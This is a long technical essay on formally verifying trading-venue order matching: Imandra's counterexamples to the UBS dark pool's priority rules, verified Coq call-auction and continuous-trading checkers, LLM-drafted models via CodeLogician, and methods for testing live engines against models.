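An engine that sorts by such a rule will still produce a list, but the list depends on the sequence in which the engine handles the orders. For example, an engine might place each new order just before the first waiting order that it outranks. Order 3 arrives first. Orders 1 and 2 then arrive with the same time stamp, and the engine must handle one of them first. If it starts with order 1, that order goes behind order 3. Order 2 outranks order 3, so it then goes to the front, and the book reads 2, 3, 1. If the engine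 starts with order 2, that order goes ahead of order 3, and order 1 then goes ahead of order 2, so the book reads 1, 2, 3. Order 1 is last in one case and first in the other, although the rules do not distinguish between the two cases. If the engine later rebuilds the book by taking the orders in the sequence 1, 2, 3, order 3 ends up in front.

Customers could not predict their place in such a queue. They would also struggle to find the fault in trading records, since each trade would look correct when compared with one other order.

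The ranking can be circular because conditional indications compete with each other on size but with firm orders on time. The authors call the rule that puts firm orders ahead at equal times "the culprit", but a second counterexample, in Imandra's runnable version, doesn't depend on that rule because its three buy orders all have different time stamps. A conditional indication arrives at time 0, a market order at time 1 and another conditional indication at time 2. The market order ranks ahead of the later indication because it is older, the later indication ranks ahead of the earlier one because it is larger, and the earlier indication ranks ahead of the market order because it is older. The smaller indication has no shares left to trade, which is unrealistic, but sizes of two shares and one share give the same circle.

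UBS could fix this in several ways. It could rank every firm order ahead of every conditional indication at the same price, then rank by time within one group and by size within the other. It could also rank all of them by time. Either rule sorts any set of orders consistently, but the two rules favour different customers, and a proof tool cannot determine which one UBS should adopt.

UBS's later public filings, reproduced on Sapinover's *UBS ATS*, explain the procedure better. The pool first tries to match firm orders, then sorts the remaining firm orders and conditional indications together to decide who gets an invitation. At least one version still ranks firm orders by price and time, and conditional indications by price, size and time, without specifying how the combined sort compares a firm order with a conditional indication. If time decides, the ordering is still circular. But the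 engine may well merge the two groups by some definite method, in which case the result would be predictable to UBS but still unclear to a customer.

### A counterexample can point to a bad property

The fourth property came from the company's own collection of checks for clients. Under this property, if two orders have the same arrival time, quantity and restrictions, and one has an effective price at least as aggressive as the other's (for a buyer, at least as high), that order should trade first. Imandra refuted the property, although it looks like common sense.

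The cause was an option that UBS had documented. A customer can peg an order to the midpoint and also set a limit. With a best bid of $20.00 and a best offer of $20.04, the midpoint is $20.02, which is above the limit of a midpoint order to buy at up to $20.01. By default that order may trade at $20.01, but the customer can choose to let it trade only at the midpoint. If the customer has chosen this and an ordinary limit order to buy at $20.00 arrived at the same moment, a seller who accepts $20.00 trades with the ordinary order, although the midpoint order has the higher effective price. Giving both orders the same setting does not prevent this, because the setting affects only midpoint orders.

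The pool does what its form describes and what the customer asked for, so the fault is in the property. The property needs another condition that excludes orders their owners have barred from trading. As the study words it, the property also fails when the two orders have equal prices, because each is then "at least as aggressive" as the other and would have to trade first.

Passmore had a similar experience with the rules of SIX Swiss Exchange, which has three market models and 22 product types. He wanted to prove that customers' identities do not affect the price of a trade, although the system uses them for other purposes. He again compared two states, this time identical except for the client IDs on the orders. The tool returned a counterexample to his first statement of the property, and the property held only after he revised that statement.

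So a counterexample shows only that the model does not satisfy the property. The fault may be in the venue's rules, in their translation into the model, or in the property, and someone who understands the market has to decide which. In the circle of three orders, the rules look faulty because no reasonable person would drop the requirement that a ranking be transitive, but a fairness property is much easier to get wrong.

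### How Imandra searches

An Imandra model is a program that can be run, written in a restricted form of the programming language OCaml. Its functions cannot change hidden data. They take in everything that matters about the venue at a given moment, including its order book, settings and market prices, and return an updated version. Aesthetic Integration's *Transparent Order Priority and Pricing* calls this snapshot a state, and the matching rules define how the venue moves from one state to the next. Customers can send a practically unlimited number of order sequences, so nobody can test them all.

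Imandra accepts a function only after proving that it always finishes. Without this rule, someone could define *f(x)* as *f(x)* + 1, a computation that never ends. Subtracting *f(x)* from both sides would then give 0 = 1, a contradiction that could be used to prove any statement.

When a user asks whether a property holds, the tool looks for inputs that make it false. Simple functions such as the UBS ranking contain only comparisons and arithmetic, which a program called a solver can handle directly. The tool found each of the published counterexamples to transitivity in less than a twentieth of a second.

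Functions that work through a list of orders are harder to check because they call themselves again for each remaining order. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool handles them. Imandra first bans these calls and uses a solver to check whether the property can fail without them. If it can, the solver has found a counterexample. If it cannot, and the solver did not need the ban to show this, the property is true. Otherwise Imandra replaces one call with the function's definition and tries again. By default it stops after a fixed number of steps.

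Their demonstration uses a function that reverses a list. Given the false claim that no list reverses to 5, 6, 7, Imandra found the counterexample 7, 6, 5 in ten steps. It found no counterexample within 25 steps to the claim that reversing a list twice always restores it, but this does not rule out a failure on a longer list. Ruling that out requires induction, as in the proof that an order book stays sorted. Imandra takes the outline of the induction from its earlier proof that the function finishes.

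Passmore and colleagues nearly always run the bounded search first, because early models and properties usually contain mistakes and trying to prove something false wastes effort. The user can run each counterexample through the model, see what happens at every step, correct the mistake and search again.

The UBS ranking shows why this takes several rounds. Imandra's first published counterexample had a best bid of 2,439, a best offer of minus 2,437 and an order with 8,367 shares left to trade out of an original three. The mathematics was correct, but no such market exists. Imandra's staff then added 19 conditions, such as positive prices and a best offer above the best bid, and obtained the circle with three different time stamps. The result no longer applies to states that the conditions exclude, which here include crossed and locked markets. One counterexample in normal conditions is enough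 to show the flaw, but a proof under the same conditions would leave crossed and locked markets unchecked.

Imandra can also divide a model's possible inputs into regions within which it behaves the same way. Slides by Aesthetic Integration show a short program that prices market and limit orders and has six regions. A limit order to buy at or above the best offer gets the best offer as its price, and one below the best offer keeps its own price. Limit orders to sell have two corresponding regions, and market orders have one for buying and one for selling. Imandra gives each region's exact boundaries, its result and a sample input. Comparing six cases with the rulebook is easier for a compliance officer than reading a program. A model of a full venue has far more regions, so the user normally restricts the question, for instance to midpoint orders in a locked market, or tells the tool not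 to look inside certain functions.

### The limits of the UBS study

Ignatovich and Passmore worked only from public documents. They never saw the pool's software or consulted UBS, and they warn that the form is ambiguous and that their model may differ from what UBS intended.

The circle depends on one of these ambiguities. The form gives one sequence of criteria for firm orders and another for conditional indications. It compares the two kinds only "for orders with the same price and time". The model includes the inferred rule that when the times differ, the earlier order goes first. This is the natural reading, since a tie-break for equal times makes little sense unless time otherwise decides. But a UBS engineer might have replied that the pool never compares the two kinds in that way, in which case the circle would come from unclear wording in the filing and not from a fault in the engine.

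The study therefore showed that the document contained a fault, which mattered because customers had no other official description of the ranking. Any reader can confirm the fault by comparing the three orders by hand. It is not evidence that the pool ever ranked real orders in a circle.

The study was also a sales document. It was part of Aesthetic Integration's entry in the UBS Future of Finance Challenge, and in it the company promises that Imandra will help UBS avoid further fines and save "considerable time and money". UBS gave the company, which had found a flaw in UBS's own filing, first place among 620 companies from 52 countries. Basar (2015), in *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning*, reported the win and described the founders, a former head of central risk trading at Deutsche Bank in London and his college roommate, a mathematician who specialised in formal verification.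 Because the founders knew both the market and formal verification, their estimate of two weeks' work may not hold for people who know only one of them.

According to the abstract, the paper shows how Imandra can automatically detect the main issues that the SEC raised, but the paper reports no results for the two properties that correspond to those issues. The study also doesn't test Imandra on the pool's design from 2008 to 2012, when the violations took place. Its successes were finding a contradiction that nobody had been looking for and showing that one property was badly stated.

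Passmore (2024) was still presenting the example to researchers nine years later, in *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra*. It was part of a procedure that starts with a model tied directly to the regulatory filing and continues with tests of the live system and a review of its trading data.

### Who writes the model

The venue's own staff know what the rules mean and can ask the programmers, but they may write the model to match the engine and miss the places where the engine breaks the rules. An outsider who has only the filing will notice its gaps but will have to guess how to fill them. Ignatovich and Passmore, for example, had to infer the meaning of one numerical setting from worked examples in the form. Passmore argues that venues should describe their matching rules formally to regulators and traders. The venue would then be responsible for translating the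 rules into a model, and others would not have to guess what the rules mean.

Even experts make mistakes when translating a venue's rules into code, and Imandra's published UBS model contains several. Under the form, two conditional indications with the same price and size rank by time, but the code doesn't compare their times, so neither ranks ahead of the other. For two firm orders with the same price and time, the last line of the ranking function returns true whichever order is passed first, so each ranks ahead of the other.

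A third mistake is in the eligibility rules. The form offers an option that allows a firm order to interact with conditional indications. In the code, turning on this option blocks the match if the conditional indication comes first in the comparison, and has no effect if the firm order comes first.

None of these mistakes affects the circle of three orders. But the study's check for transitivity could not have found the third mistake, because the ranking function never uses the eligibility rules. Two of the three would have been exposed by checking that two orders never both rank ahead of each other and that the eligibility function gives the same result whichever order it takes first. To find the missing time rule, someone would have to compare the code with the form or require that every difference in time break a tie.

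### Models drafted by AI

Writing formal models takes scarce skills, and language models can now do part of the work. Lin and colleagues at Imandra describe CodeLogician, in which a language model translates a Python program into Imandra's language and the proof tool then analyses the result. The language model has to rewrite loops as functions that call themselves and turn hidden changes of data into explicit inputs and outputs. If the proof tool rejects the draft, the language model gets the error messages and tries again, and it can ask a person for help.

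When part of a program depends on outside software that CodeLogician cannot inspect, CodeLogician represents that part as an "opaque" function, with a known output type and unknown behaviour. A proof then has to hold whatever the function returns. In a model of a dark pool, the opaque function could represent the software that supplies market prices. The user can make more properties provable by adding an assumption, such as that the best bid never exceeds the best offer. The assumption stays visible in the model, so a reviewer can see that proofs relying on it do not cover crossed markets.

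The paper tests the approach on 50 specially written programs modelled on real systems, including an options market maker and a nuclear reactor's safety controls, with three questions about each. Five language models from late 2025 answered from the Python code alone. Four other language models scored the answers on seven measures, such as whether an answer found the exact boundaries between behaviours. Average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The five models were best at following the flow of a program (0.75) and worst at estimating how many distinct behaviours it has (0.19). The paper concludes that CodeLogician closes a gap of 41 to 47 percentage points.

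The benchmark behind that figure treats CodeLogician's own answers as the correct ones, so CodeLogician scores 1 by definition and the gap measures how far the other answers differ from its own. If CodeLogician had mistranslated a program, a language model that read the original correctly would have lost points. The score for counting behaviours is especially harsh, because it compares an estimate with the exact number of regions that Imandra produces, and an answer that is off by one loses half the marks. The benchmark suggests that language models reading code on their own missed many cases, though newer ones would probably do better. It does not measure how often CodeLogician translates programs accurately, which a venue or regulator would most need to know.

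The paper's trading examples are more informative. One involves a London Stock Exchange rule that an order due to expire during an auction must stay until the auction's trades are complete. The program followed this rule by moving the order's expiry to one tick of the clock after the auction's scheduled end. Another feature could postpone the end of the auction. CodeLogician found a case in which the order's expiry and the auction's end were both due at time 2,700 and the auction was postponed by one tick. Both then happened at 2,701, which the rules do not allow. Like the fault at EDGX in 2010, this one appeared only when the features were combined. But the program was Imandra's own extended version of the exchange's rules, so the example is not evidence of a fault at the exchange.

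A second example covers the same exchange's fees. CodeLogician proved that an order which must trade immediately or be cancelled always costs exactly one penny more than an otherwise identical order that lasts all day. It also found the trade size below which a minimum charge applies. The accompanying text, which no proof tool checked, wrongly gives a minimum charge of 11p on a £1,000 trade as 11 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or 24 times the standard rate of 0.45 basis points. The correct figure is 1.1 basis points, or about 2.4 times the standard rate.

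The last example is a small program for netting, in which parties who owe each other money replace many payments with a few. CodeLogician found that the program accepted negative amounts and that rounding errors could stop the balances from adding up to zero. It also tested the requirement that netting must not increase anyone's exposure. The paper's counterexample is a single trade of −10,834 in which the payer and the receiver have the same empty name, and the paper gives the resulting total exposure as 21,668. But the paper's Python function keeps one balance per name, so it would add and subtract the same amount, leaving zero. Either the formal model treats the two parties as different, or the paper's example or its explanation is wrong.

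A user would notice such a discrepancy by running each counterexample through the original program. Lin and colleagues count a translation as correct if it gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, at the chosen level of detail. Each region supplies a sample input on which to compare the two. A mistranslation that produces a false alarm will usually be found this way, because somebody will investigate the alarm. One that makes a false property provable is more dangerous, because people rarely investigate a successful proof.

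CodeLogician starts from code, so it could draft a model of what a trading venue's engine does, but not of what the venue promised in its filing. A regulator would want both. A filing cannot be run on sample inputs as code can, so its only test cases are any worked examples the venue provides, and translating it depends much more on human reading.

Two people, or two language models, could translate the same filing separately, and a proof tool could then search for orders that the two versions rank differently. Each such case would point to a mistake in one version or an ambiguous sentence in the filing. The sentence in UBS's form about firm orders and conditional indications would have been a likely place for the two versions to differ. The method would not find a misreading that both translators shared. Where a sentence was ambiguous, only UBS could have settled which reading was right.

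## Specifying order matching completely enough to check an exchange's trades

An engine could satisfy every property in the UBS study and still give customers the wrong trades, because nobody has shown that the list is complete. For markets simpler than a dark pool, a group of computer scientists has found short lists of properties that fully determine how much of each order is filled. A regulator can therefore run one trusted engine on an exchange's recorded orders and compare the results, without seeing the exchange's software.

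The group writes its definitions and proofs in Coq. An early paper by Sarswat and Singh covered only orders for a single unit. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh, 2021) extended the method to orders of any size. *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) streamlined the definitions and made the programs faster. (Raja and Natarajan are the same person.) The 2024 version has about 450 lemmas and theorems in 9,000 lines of Coq.

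### What a call auction has to satisfy

Many exchanges open the trading day with a call auction. They collect orders for a fixed period and then match them all at once, at a single price. In the Coq model, each order is either a bid (to buy) or an ask (to sell) and has an identifier, a time stamp, a size and a limit price. A trade has a bid, an ask, a quantity and a price. An order *o* is more competitive than another order *o′* on the same side, written *o* ≻ *o′*, if it ranks ahead under price-time priority.

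In the table, *M* is a set of trades, Vol(*M*) is the total quantity traded in *M*, and traded(*M*, *o*) is the quantity traded for order *o* in *M*.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Each trade joins a bid to an ask with a limit no higher than the bid's, and no order trades more than its size | price(*b*) ≥ price(*a*) for each trade between *b* and *a*; traded(*M*, *o*) ≤ size(*o*) for each order |
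| Individually rational | Each trade's price lies between the two limits | price(*a*) ≤ trade price ≤ price(*b*) |
| Uniform | All trades have the same price | trade price = *p* for every trade in *M* |
| Fair | If an order trades at all, every more competitive order on its side trades in full | if *o* ≻ *o′* and traded(*M*, *o′*) > 0, then traded(*M*, *o*) = size(*o*) |
| Maximum | No other matching trades more | Vol(*M*) ≥ Vol(*M′*) for every matching *M′* |
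| Optimal-uniform | *M* is uniform and no other uniform matching trades more | Vol(*M*) ≥ Vol(*M′*) for every uniform matching *M′* |

Natarajan lists individual rationality as a separate property, while Garg and colleagues build it into the definition of a matching. Their "maximum" matching therefore has the largest volume possible while respecting everyone's limit price.

Coq checks proofs, but people have to check that the definitions mean what they should. In the 2024 paper, the printed Coq definition of a maximum matching swaps "and" and "implies". Taken literally, it requires every conceivable list of trades to be a valid matching, so no matching could be maximum. The error is presumably only in the printed text, because with that definition Coq would have rejected the proof that the group's algorithm produces maximum matchings. The printed definition of optimal-uniform has the same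 error.

### Twenty units at one price, or thirty at three

Suppose three buyers want 10 units each and will pay at most 105, 102 and 99 per unit, and three sellers offer 10 units each and will accept at least 98, 101 and 104. Demand at a price is the quantity buyers would take at that price, and supply is the quantity sellers would provide.

| Price | Demand | Supply | Most that can trade if everyone pays this price | Demand plus supply |
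|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 101 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 102 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 103 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 104 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

At most 20 units can trade at a single price, either 101 or 102. But if the auctioneer pairs the buyer at 105 with the seller at 104, 102 with 101, and 99 with 98, all 30 units trade. Those three trades cannot share a price, because the buyer at 99 will pay no more than 99 and the seller at 104 will accept no less than 104.

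No matching in this auction is therefore individually rational, uniform and maximum at once. Fairness does not cause this conflict. The 30-unit matching is fair because every order trades in full, and Garg and colleagues prove that any matching can be made fair without losing volume. The auctioneer has to choose between maximum volume and a single price. Financial regulators generally choose the single price, because traders who get different prices for the same product at the same moment may well feel cheated.

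The last column of the table gives an upper limit on the volume of any matching, at one price or many. For every matching *M* and every price *p*,

Vol(*M*) ≤ demand(*p*) + supply(*p*).

The proof of this demand-supply inequality divides the trades into those whose buyer has a limit of at least *p* and those whose buyer has a lower limit. The first group cannot exceed demand at *p*. In the second group, each seller's limit is no higher than the buyer's and is therefore below *p*, so the group cannot exceed supply at *p*.

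At a price of 100, the limit in the example is 30 units, which is obvious when the buyers want only 30 units in total. If another buyer joins at 95 and another seller at 107, each side has 40 units. But demand at 100 is still 20 and supply is still 10, so at most 30 units can be matched.

### The matching algorithm

Garg and colleagues' algorithm for a single-price auction works as follows:

1. Sort the bids from the highest price to the lowest and the asks from the lowest to the highest, with earlier orders first at equal prices.
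2. Compare the first bid with the first ask.
3. If the bid's limit is at least the ask's, record a trade for the smaller of their two remaining quantities. Subtract it from both orders and remove any order with nothing left.
4. If the bid's limit is lower, remove the ask.
5. Repeat from step 2 until one list is empty.
6. Give every trade the limit price of the ask in the last trade.

In the example, the bid at 105 trades with the ask at 98, and the bid at 102 trades with the ask at 101. The bid at 99 is too low for the ask at 104, so the algorithm removes that ask and stops. All 20 units trade at 101, the limit of the last matched ask. This price is acceptable to everyone who trades because the algorithm takes asks in rising order and bids in falling order, so every matched seller asked for 101 or less and every matched buyer bid 102 or more.

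Garg and colleagues prove by induction that no other single-price matching can trade more than the algorithm's. They take any other single-price matching and first make it fair, which ensures that the best bid and the best ask both trade enough for the next step. If the best bid trades with some other seller, and the best ask with some other buyer, they swap the partners for one unit, so that the best bid and best ask trade with each other and the other two orders do the same. All four orders already trade at the single price, so the swap breaks no limit and leaves the volume unchanged. After enough swaps, the matching contains the algorithm's first trade. Removing that trade from both matchings leaves a smaller auction, to which the same argument applies.

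To maximize volume, the algorithm sorts the asks from the highest price to the lowest and keeps a separate price for each pair. It matches the highest bid with the highest ask that buyer can afford, which leaves the lower asks for buyers with lower limits. In the example, this gives the three pairs that trade 30 units.

The algorithm can also be unfair. If the only buyer were the one at 105, it would match them with the seller at 104 and leave out the one at 98. A last step fixes this by reassigning the trades, from the lowest price up, to the sellers in order of competitiveness. The seller at 98 then gets the trade at the existing price of 104. This never makes a seller trade below their limit, because the trades at or below any given price originally had sellers who accepted that price, so there is always enough supply at that price to fill them.

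### Why every order's quantity is fixed

More than one matching can be "fair and optimal-uniform", so a regulator who compared two lists of trades line by line could raise a false alarm. In the example, the bid at 105 could trade with the ask at 98 and the bid at 102 with the ask at 101, or the bid at 105 could trade with the ask at 101 and the bid at 102 with the ask at 98. Both matchings are fair and trade 20 units at 101, and each customer gets the same result either way.

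However, under Garg and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, if two fair matchings of the same orders have the same volume, every order trades the same quantity in both.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some bid *b* trades more in *M*₁ than in *M*₂. The matchings have the same total volume, so some other bid *b′* must trade more in *M*₂ than in *M*₁. No two orders have the same time stamp, so one of these bids is more competitive than the other. If *b* is more competitive, then *M*₂ is unfair, because it leaves *b* partly unfilled while *b′* trades. If *b′* is more competitive, then *M*₁ is unfair for the same reason. Both cases contradict the assumption that the matchings are fair. The argument for asks is the same.

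The theorem needs both fairness and equal volume. An auction that matches nobody is fair, because no order trades ahead of a better one, but its volume is zero. Without fairness, auctions with equal volume can still divide the units differently. If the seller at 101 had only 5 units, 15 units could trade at 101. The buyer at 105 should get 10 of them and the buyer at 102 the other 5, but an unfair auctioneer could give 5 to the buyer at 105 and 10 to the buyer at 102 without changing the volume or the price.

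This makes an automatic checker possible. The checker runs the verified algorithm on the exchange's recorded orders and compares the total each order traded in the algorithm's output with its total in the exchange's records. If any order's totals differ, the exchange's matching was unfair or did not reach the largest single-price volume, unless the records are wrong. If all the totals agree, the matching was fair and had the right volume, because the definition of fairness depends only on how much each order trades, not on who trades with whom. The checker can confirm directly from the records that all trades had one price and respected everyone's limits.

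The properties don't fully determine the price. In the example, an exchange that chose 102 instead of 101 would pass every test, but the buyers would pay 20 more in total. Real exchanges have further rules for choosing among such prices, and a regulator would have to check those separately.

A regulator could also check a call auction without a verified program, using the records to check fairness and a table of demand and supply to find the largest single-price volume. The verified program has the advantage of identifying which orders got too much or too little.

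### One hundred stocks on one day

Natarajan and his co-authors tried the checker on one day of data from an unnamed major stock exchange, covering the 100 largest stocks by market value. Traders can change or withdraw their orders before the auction, so the researchers first reduced the records to the final version of each order. The model requires a limit price for every order, so they gave market sell orders a limit of zero and market buy orders the largest whole number that their programming language, OCaml, can represent.

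For 97 stocks, every order had traded exactly the quantity the verified program computed. For the other three, the checker printed "Violation detected!" In each, the exchange had left a market sell order unmatched, although it had matched market buy orders. These were the only market sell orders in the data. When the researchers removed them, the checker found no differences in any stock.

The raw records also show an update to each of the three orders that set its limit to the auction price and its time stamp to the exact microsecond of the auction. No trader could plausibly have sent such an update, and the authors suspect that the exchange's system generated it. If so, the exchange may have been turning market sell orders into limit orders that ranked last among sellers at the auction price. Market sell orders would normally rank first, because the seller is willing to accept any price.

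The paper does not claim that the exchange broke its rules. The exchange may have had a rule for market sell orders that the researchers did not know about, and "violation" here means a departure from their specification. The agreement on 97 stocks is better evidence for the method than the three alarms, because it suggests that a few lines of definitions capture almost everything this auction does. The disagreement also involved market orders, which the researchers had translated by hand. Coq had checked the matching program, but not the data preparation or the scripts that compared the results.

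### Three properties for continuous trading

After the opening auction, most exchanges match each order as it arrives. In 2021, Natarajan and his co-authors called the existing specifications of continuous trading vague and considered this an obstacle to verified programs. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, supplied a precise one. Their engine takes the waiting bids, the waiting asks and one instruction to buy, sell or delete, and it returns a set of trades and the orders that are still waiting. It has to satisfy three properties:

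- **Positive bid-ask spread.** After each instruction, every waiting bid is priced below every waiting ask, so no two waiting orders could trade with each other.
- **Price-time priority.** If a waiting order trades, every more competitive waiting order on its side trades in full.
- **Conservation.** The trades form a valid matching, and the orders left waiting are exactly the earlier ones plus the new one, less what has traded or been deleted. Their prices, time stamps and identifiers do not change.

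Suppose Ana is waiting to sell 10 units at 101, Ben arrived later with the same offer, and Carla wants 103. A buyer now bids for 15 units at up to 102. If the engine traded only 12, the buyer's bid for the remaining 3 at 102 would be higher than Ben's remaining offer at 101, so the spread would not be positive. If Ana sold 8 and Ben 7, the engine would break price-time priority. Ana must therefore sell 10 and Ben 5. Conservation is also needed because an engine that deleted every order would satisfy the other two properties.

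Garg and Sarswat prove that the three properties together determine the output for every sequence of orders. Before an instruction arrives, no waiting orders can trade with each other, so every new trade involves the new order. The engine must leave a positive spread, so it has to trade as much as possible. Price-time priority then fixes how much each waiting order trades, by the same argument as in the call auction. Conservation fixes what remains in the book, and the same reasoning applies to the next instruction.

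The result is stronger than the one for auctions. The new order is one party to every trade, so the quantities also determine who trades with whom. But this model leaves out trade prices, since a program can calculate them from the two orders given a rule, such as using the waiting order's price. Without this calculation, the checker would not detect that a seller on EDGX had received $10.005 instead of $10.01.

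A shorter list of properties can miss serious mistakes. *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework* (Cervesato, Khan and colleagues, 2019) had described a similar market in linear logic, where a step uses up the facts it relies on, much as a trade uses up an order. The paper proved that the best bid always stays below the best ask and that trades happen only at one of those two prices, but left price-time priority for later work. It describes a market order as trading until it is full or nobody is left to trade with. In two of the printed rules, however, the unfilled part becomes a limit order, at a price the paper describes as never used. Both proved properties hold with or without this mistake.

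### Translating real orders

The 2022 model has only three kinds of instruction, so Garg and Sarswat translate an exchange's other instructions into these before running the checker. An immediate-or-cancel order, which must trade at once or disappear, becomes an ordinary order followed by a deletion. A stop-loss order waits until the market reaches a certain price. Garg and Sarswat insert it at the trigger time in the exchange's records, so the checker cannot detect whether the exchange triggered it too early or too late.

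Each update to an order becomes a deletion followed by a new order. At the exchange that provided the data, an order keeps its old time stamp if the trader only reduces its size, and gets a new one if the trader increases the size or changes the price. The published theorem assumes that time stamps increase from one instruction to the next, so it does not cover an order that returns with its old time stamp. The result probably still holds in that case, because the proof seems to need only that waiting orders have different time stamps.

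Garg and Sarswat tested the checker on two stocks, which took less than a second. The first had about 16,000 instructions and no mismatch. The second had about 15,000 and one mismatch, because the records listed an instruction to delete an order before the order itself. The fault may be in the exchange's record-keeping rather than its order matching. Two stocks is a very small sample, and the paper reports no larger trial on real continuous trading.

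### From days to minutes

The 2022 program kept waiting orders in sorted lists. It may have to pass thousands of orders to insert a new one, so the time to process *n* orders grows roughly with *n*². For a product with ten million orders a day, it would have needed several days to check one day's trading.

Garg and Sarswat (2024) replaced the lists with red-black trees in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*. These branching structures stay balanced as they grow, so finding a place among a million orders takes at most a few dozen steps. Buyers and sellers have two trees each. One is sorted by competitiveness, for matching, and the other by identifier, because an instruction to delete an order gives only its identifier. The total time now grows with *n* log *n*. Garg and Sarswat measured both programs on randomly generated orders.

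| Orders | 2022 program | 2024 program |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 min 1 s | 2 s |
| 1,000,000 | 53 min 47 s | 10 s |
| 2,000,000 | 4 h 20 min | 20 s |
| 10,000,000 | Not run | 1 min 47 s |

If the old program's running time kept growing with the square of the number of orders, ten million orders would take it about four and a half days.

No matching program can improve on *n* log *n* time by more than a constant factor, because matching is at least as hard as sorting, which is known to have the same limit. Suppose *n* buyers each bid for one unit, and then *n* sellers who will accept any price arrive one at a time. The engine must match the highest bid first, then the next highest, and so on, so its trades list the bids in sorted order.

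The authors proved that the faster program produces the same trades as the old one after every instruction, for every valid sequence of orders, instead of proving the three properties again. This took about 1,500 new lines of Coq. It was more work than they had expected because of a gap in Coq's standard library.

The library includes red-black trees with machine-checked guarantees. One guarantee is that after an item *x* is added to a tree, an item *y* is in the tree if and only if *y* equals *x* or was there before. But "equals" and "is in" compare only the items' keys, so when the key is an order's identifier, the guarantee covers only the identifier. If a program added order 7, for 100 shares at 101, a faulty tree could store it as one share at 50 and the guarantee would still hold.

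The library's code did not have this fault. Garg and Sarswat worked through it and proved the stronger guarantee they needed, that if *x*'s key is new, the tree afterwards contains exactly *x* and the items that were there before, unchanged. They strengthened the guarantees for removing and listing items in the same way. They found no earlier work that used this part of the library, which may be why nobody had noticed the gap. The library's original proof was correct, but the statement it proved was too weak, as with the sorting function that returns an empty list.

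### Orders and events outside the models

Every order in these models has a fixed price and is ranked only by price and time, so many of the orders in the enforcement cases would not fit. Exchanges commonly rank displayed orders ahead of hidden ones at the same price, even if the hidden ones arrived first, and the checker would report this as a breach of price-time priority. Garg and Sarswat mention iceberg orders, which display only part of their size, as a case that the matching algorithm itself should handle. They also leave open how to specify the New York Stock Exchange's parity rules, which do not rank orders by price and time alone.

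Someone could handle pegged orders by translating each change in the NBBO into a deletion and a new order for every pegged order. This would require knowing which NBBO the engine was using at that moment and which time stamp each order received, and Direct Edge's rules were vague about the sequence of orders after such a change.

With conditional indications and minimum quantities, even the positive spread property can fail. If a buyer at $20.02 wants at least 500 shares and a seller at $20.00 has only 100, the engine correctly leaves both orders waiting. The post-only orders on EDGX similarly left a buyer and a seller waiting at the same price. To cover such a venue, somebody would have to restate the three properties with exceptions and prove again that they determine the output.

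The proofs also treat auctions and continuous trading as separate markets, while a real exchange moves from one to the other during the day. Neither theorem covers which unfilled orders carry over from the opening auction, what time stamps they receive, or what happens if the exchange postpones an auction. The clash CodeLogician found between an order's expiry and a postponed auction therefore falls outside both theorems.

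Both checkers also assume that the recorded sequence of orders is correct. If an exchange gives a favoured trader's order too early a time stamp, the matching can follow price-time priority exactly and still be unfair. On a large platform, several servers usually have to agree on the sequence. *Federated Formal Verification* (Falda, 2026) describes proofs about how servers reach this agreement in Mercury, a trading platform at the exchange operator Bullish, and about the platform's financial arithmetic. AI agents searched for the proofs, and tools such as Coq and Lean checked them. In 17 hours of active work, the agents proved all 26 statements about server agreement that the team had previously assumed.

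The work also uncovered four bugs in production code. One of them, a mismatch in numerical scale, overcharged holders of perpetual futures by a factor of a trillion. These contracts have no expiry date, and their holders make regular payments to each other. A checker for order matching would have missed the bug, since the trades themselves could have been correct. Falda acknowledges an important weakness in the work, which is that when a theorem from one tool stands in for a requirement written in another, a person has to judge that the two mean the same thing, and nobody has yet proved that they do.

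Other concerns about markets do not follow from the matching rules. In *Emergent Behaviour in Financial Markets*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) separate an engine's core properties, such as priority, from the strategies that traders adopt and from results such as liquidity and stability. A proof about strategies has to cover the possible sequences of traders' actions. Three traders with four actions each can act in about 34,000 sequences, and four traders with five actions each in almost 12 billion. Researchers therefore mostly rely on simulation, which covers only some of them. One strategy they study is sniping, in which a fast trader takes an outdated offer before its owner can withdraw it. Every such trade can follow price-time priority and pass the checker.

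## Checking that the running system follows the verified model

The checkers for auctions and continuous trading replay an exchange's recorded orders through a verified program and compare the results with the exchange's own. Replay is one of four common ways to connect a formal model to the software that handles live orders. A venue can also generate tests from the model and run them on its engine, deploy the code that a proof assistant extracts from a proof, or build assertions into the engine to check that stated properties hold as it runs.

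Suppose a dark pool's rules require midpoint orders to trade at the exact midpoint of the NBBO, including half cents, and forbid them from trading in a crossed market. For each method, the table gives one fault in the pool's engine that the method would catch and one that it would miss.

| Method | What a clean result means | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated from the model | Engine and model agree on at least one input for each of the model's behaviours | The engine trades in a crossed market | The engine rounds $20.015 to $20.02, but the test used a midpoint of $20.01 |
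| Replay of trading data | They agree on everything that happened in the period | The engine rounded $20.015 to $20.02 in a trade yesterday | The engine trades in crossed markets, but the market did not cross yesterday |
| Code extracted from the proof | The matching code is a translation of the verified program | A programmer's slip in rewriting the midpoint formula (nobody rewrites it) | The program that supplies the prices reads cents as dollars |
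| Generated assertions | The stated properties held whenever the engine checked them | A buyer pays more than their limit | The engine trades at a wrong price within both limits, and no property covers this |

### Tests generated from the model

Imandra supplies a sample input for each region of inputs on which a model behaves the same way. Running the model on that sample gives the expected result, so software can write one test per region without anyone working out the answers by hand. Lin and colleagues show this with a small program for discounts. Premium customers get a discount of 20 on orders above 100 and 10 on other orders, while standard customers get 10 and 0. The program has four regions, and a companion tool writes a Python test for each. The two tests for standard customers use orders of 0 and 101.

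These two tests would catch a program that never gave standard customers a discount. But a program that started the discount at 100 would pass both, because it differs from the model only at 100. Programmers often get such boundaries wrong, so a good set of tests needs an input on each side of every boundary, here 100 and 101.

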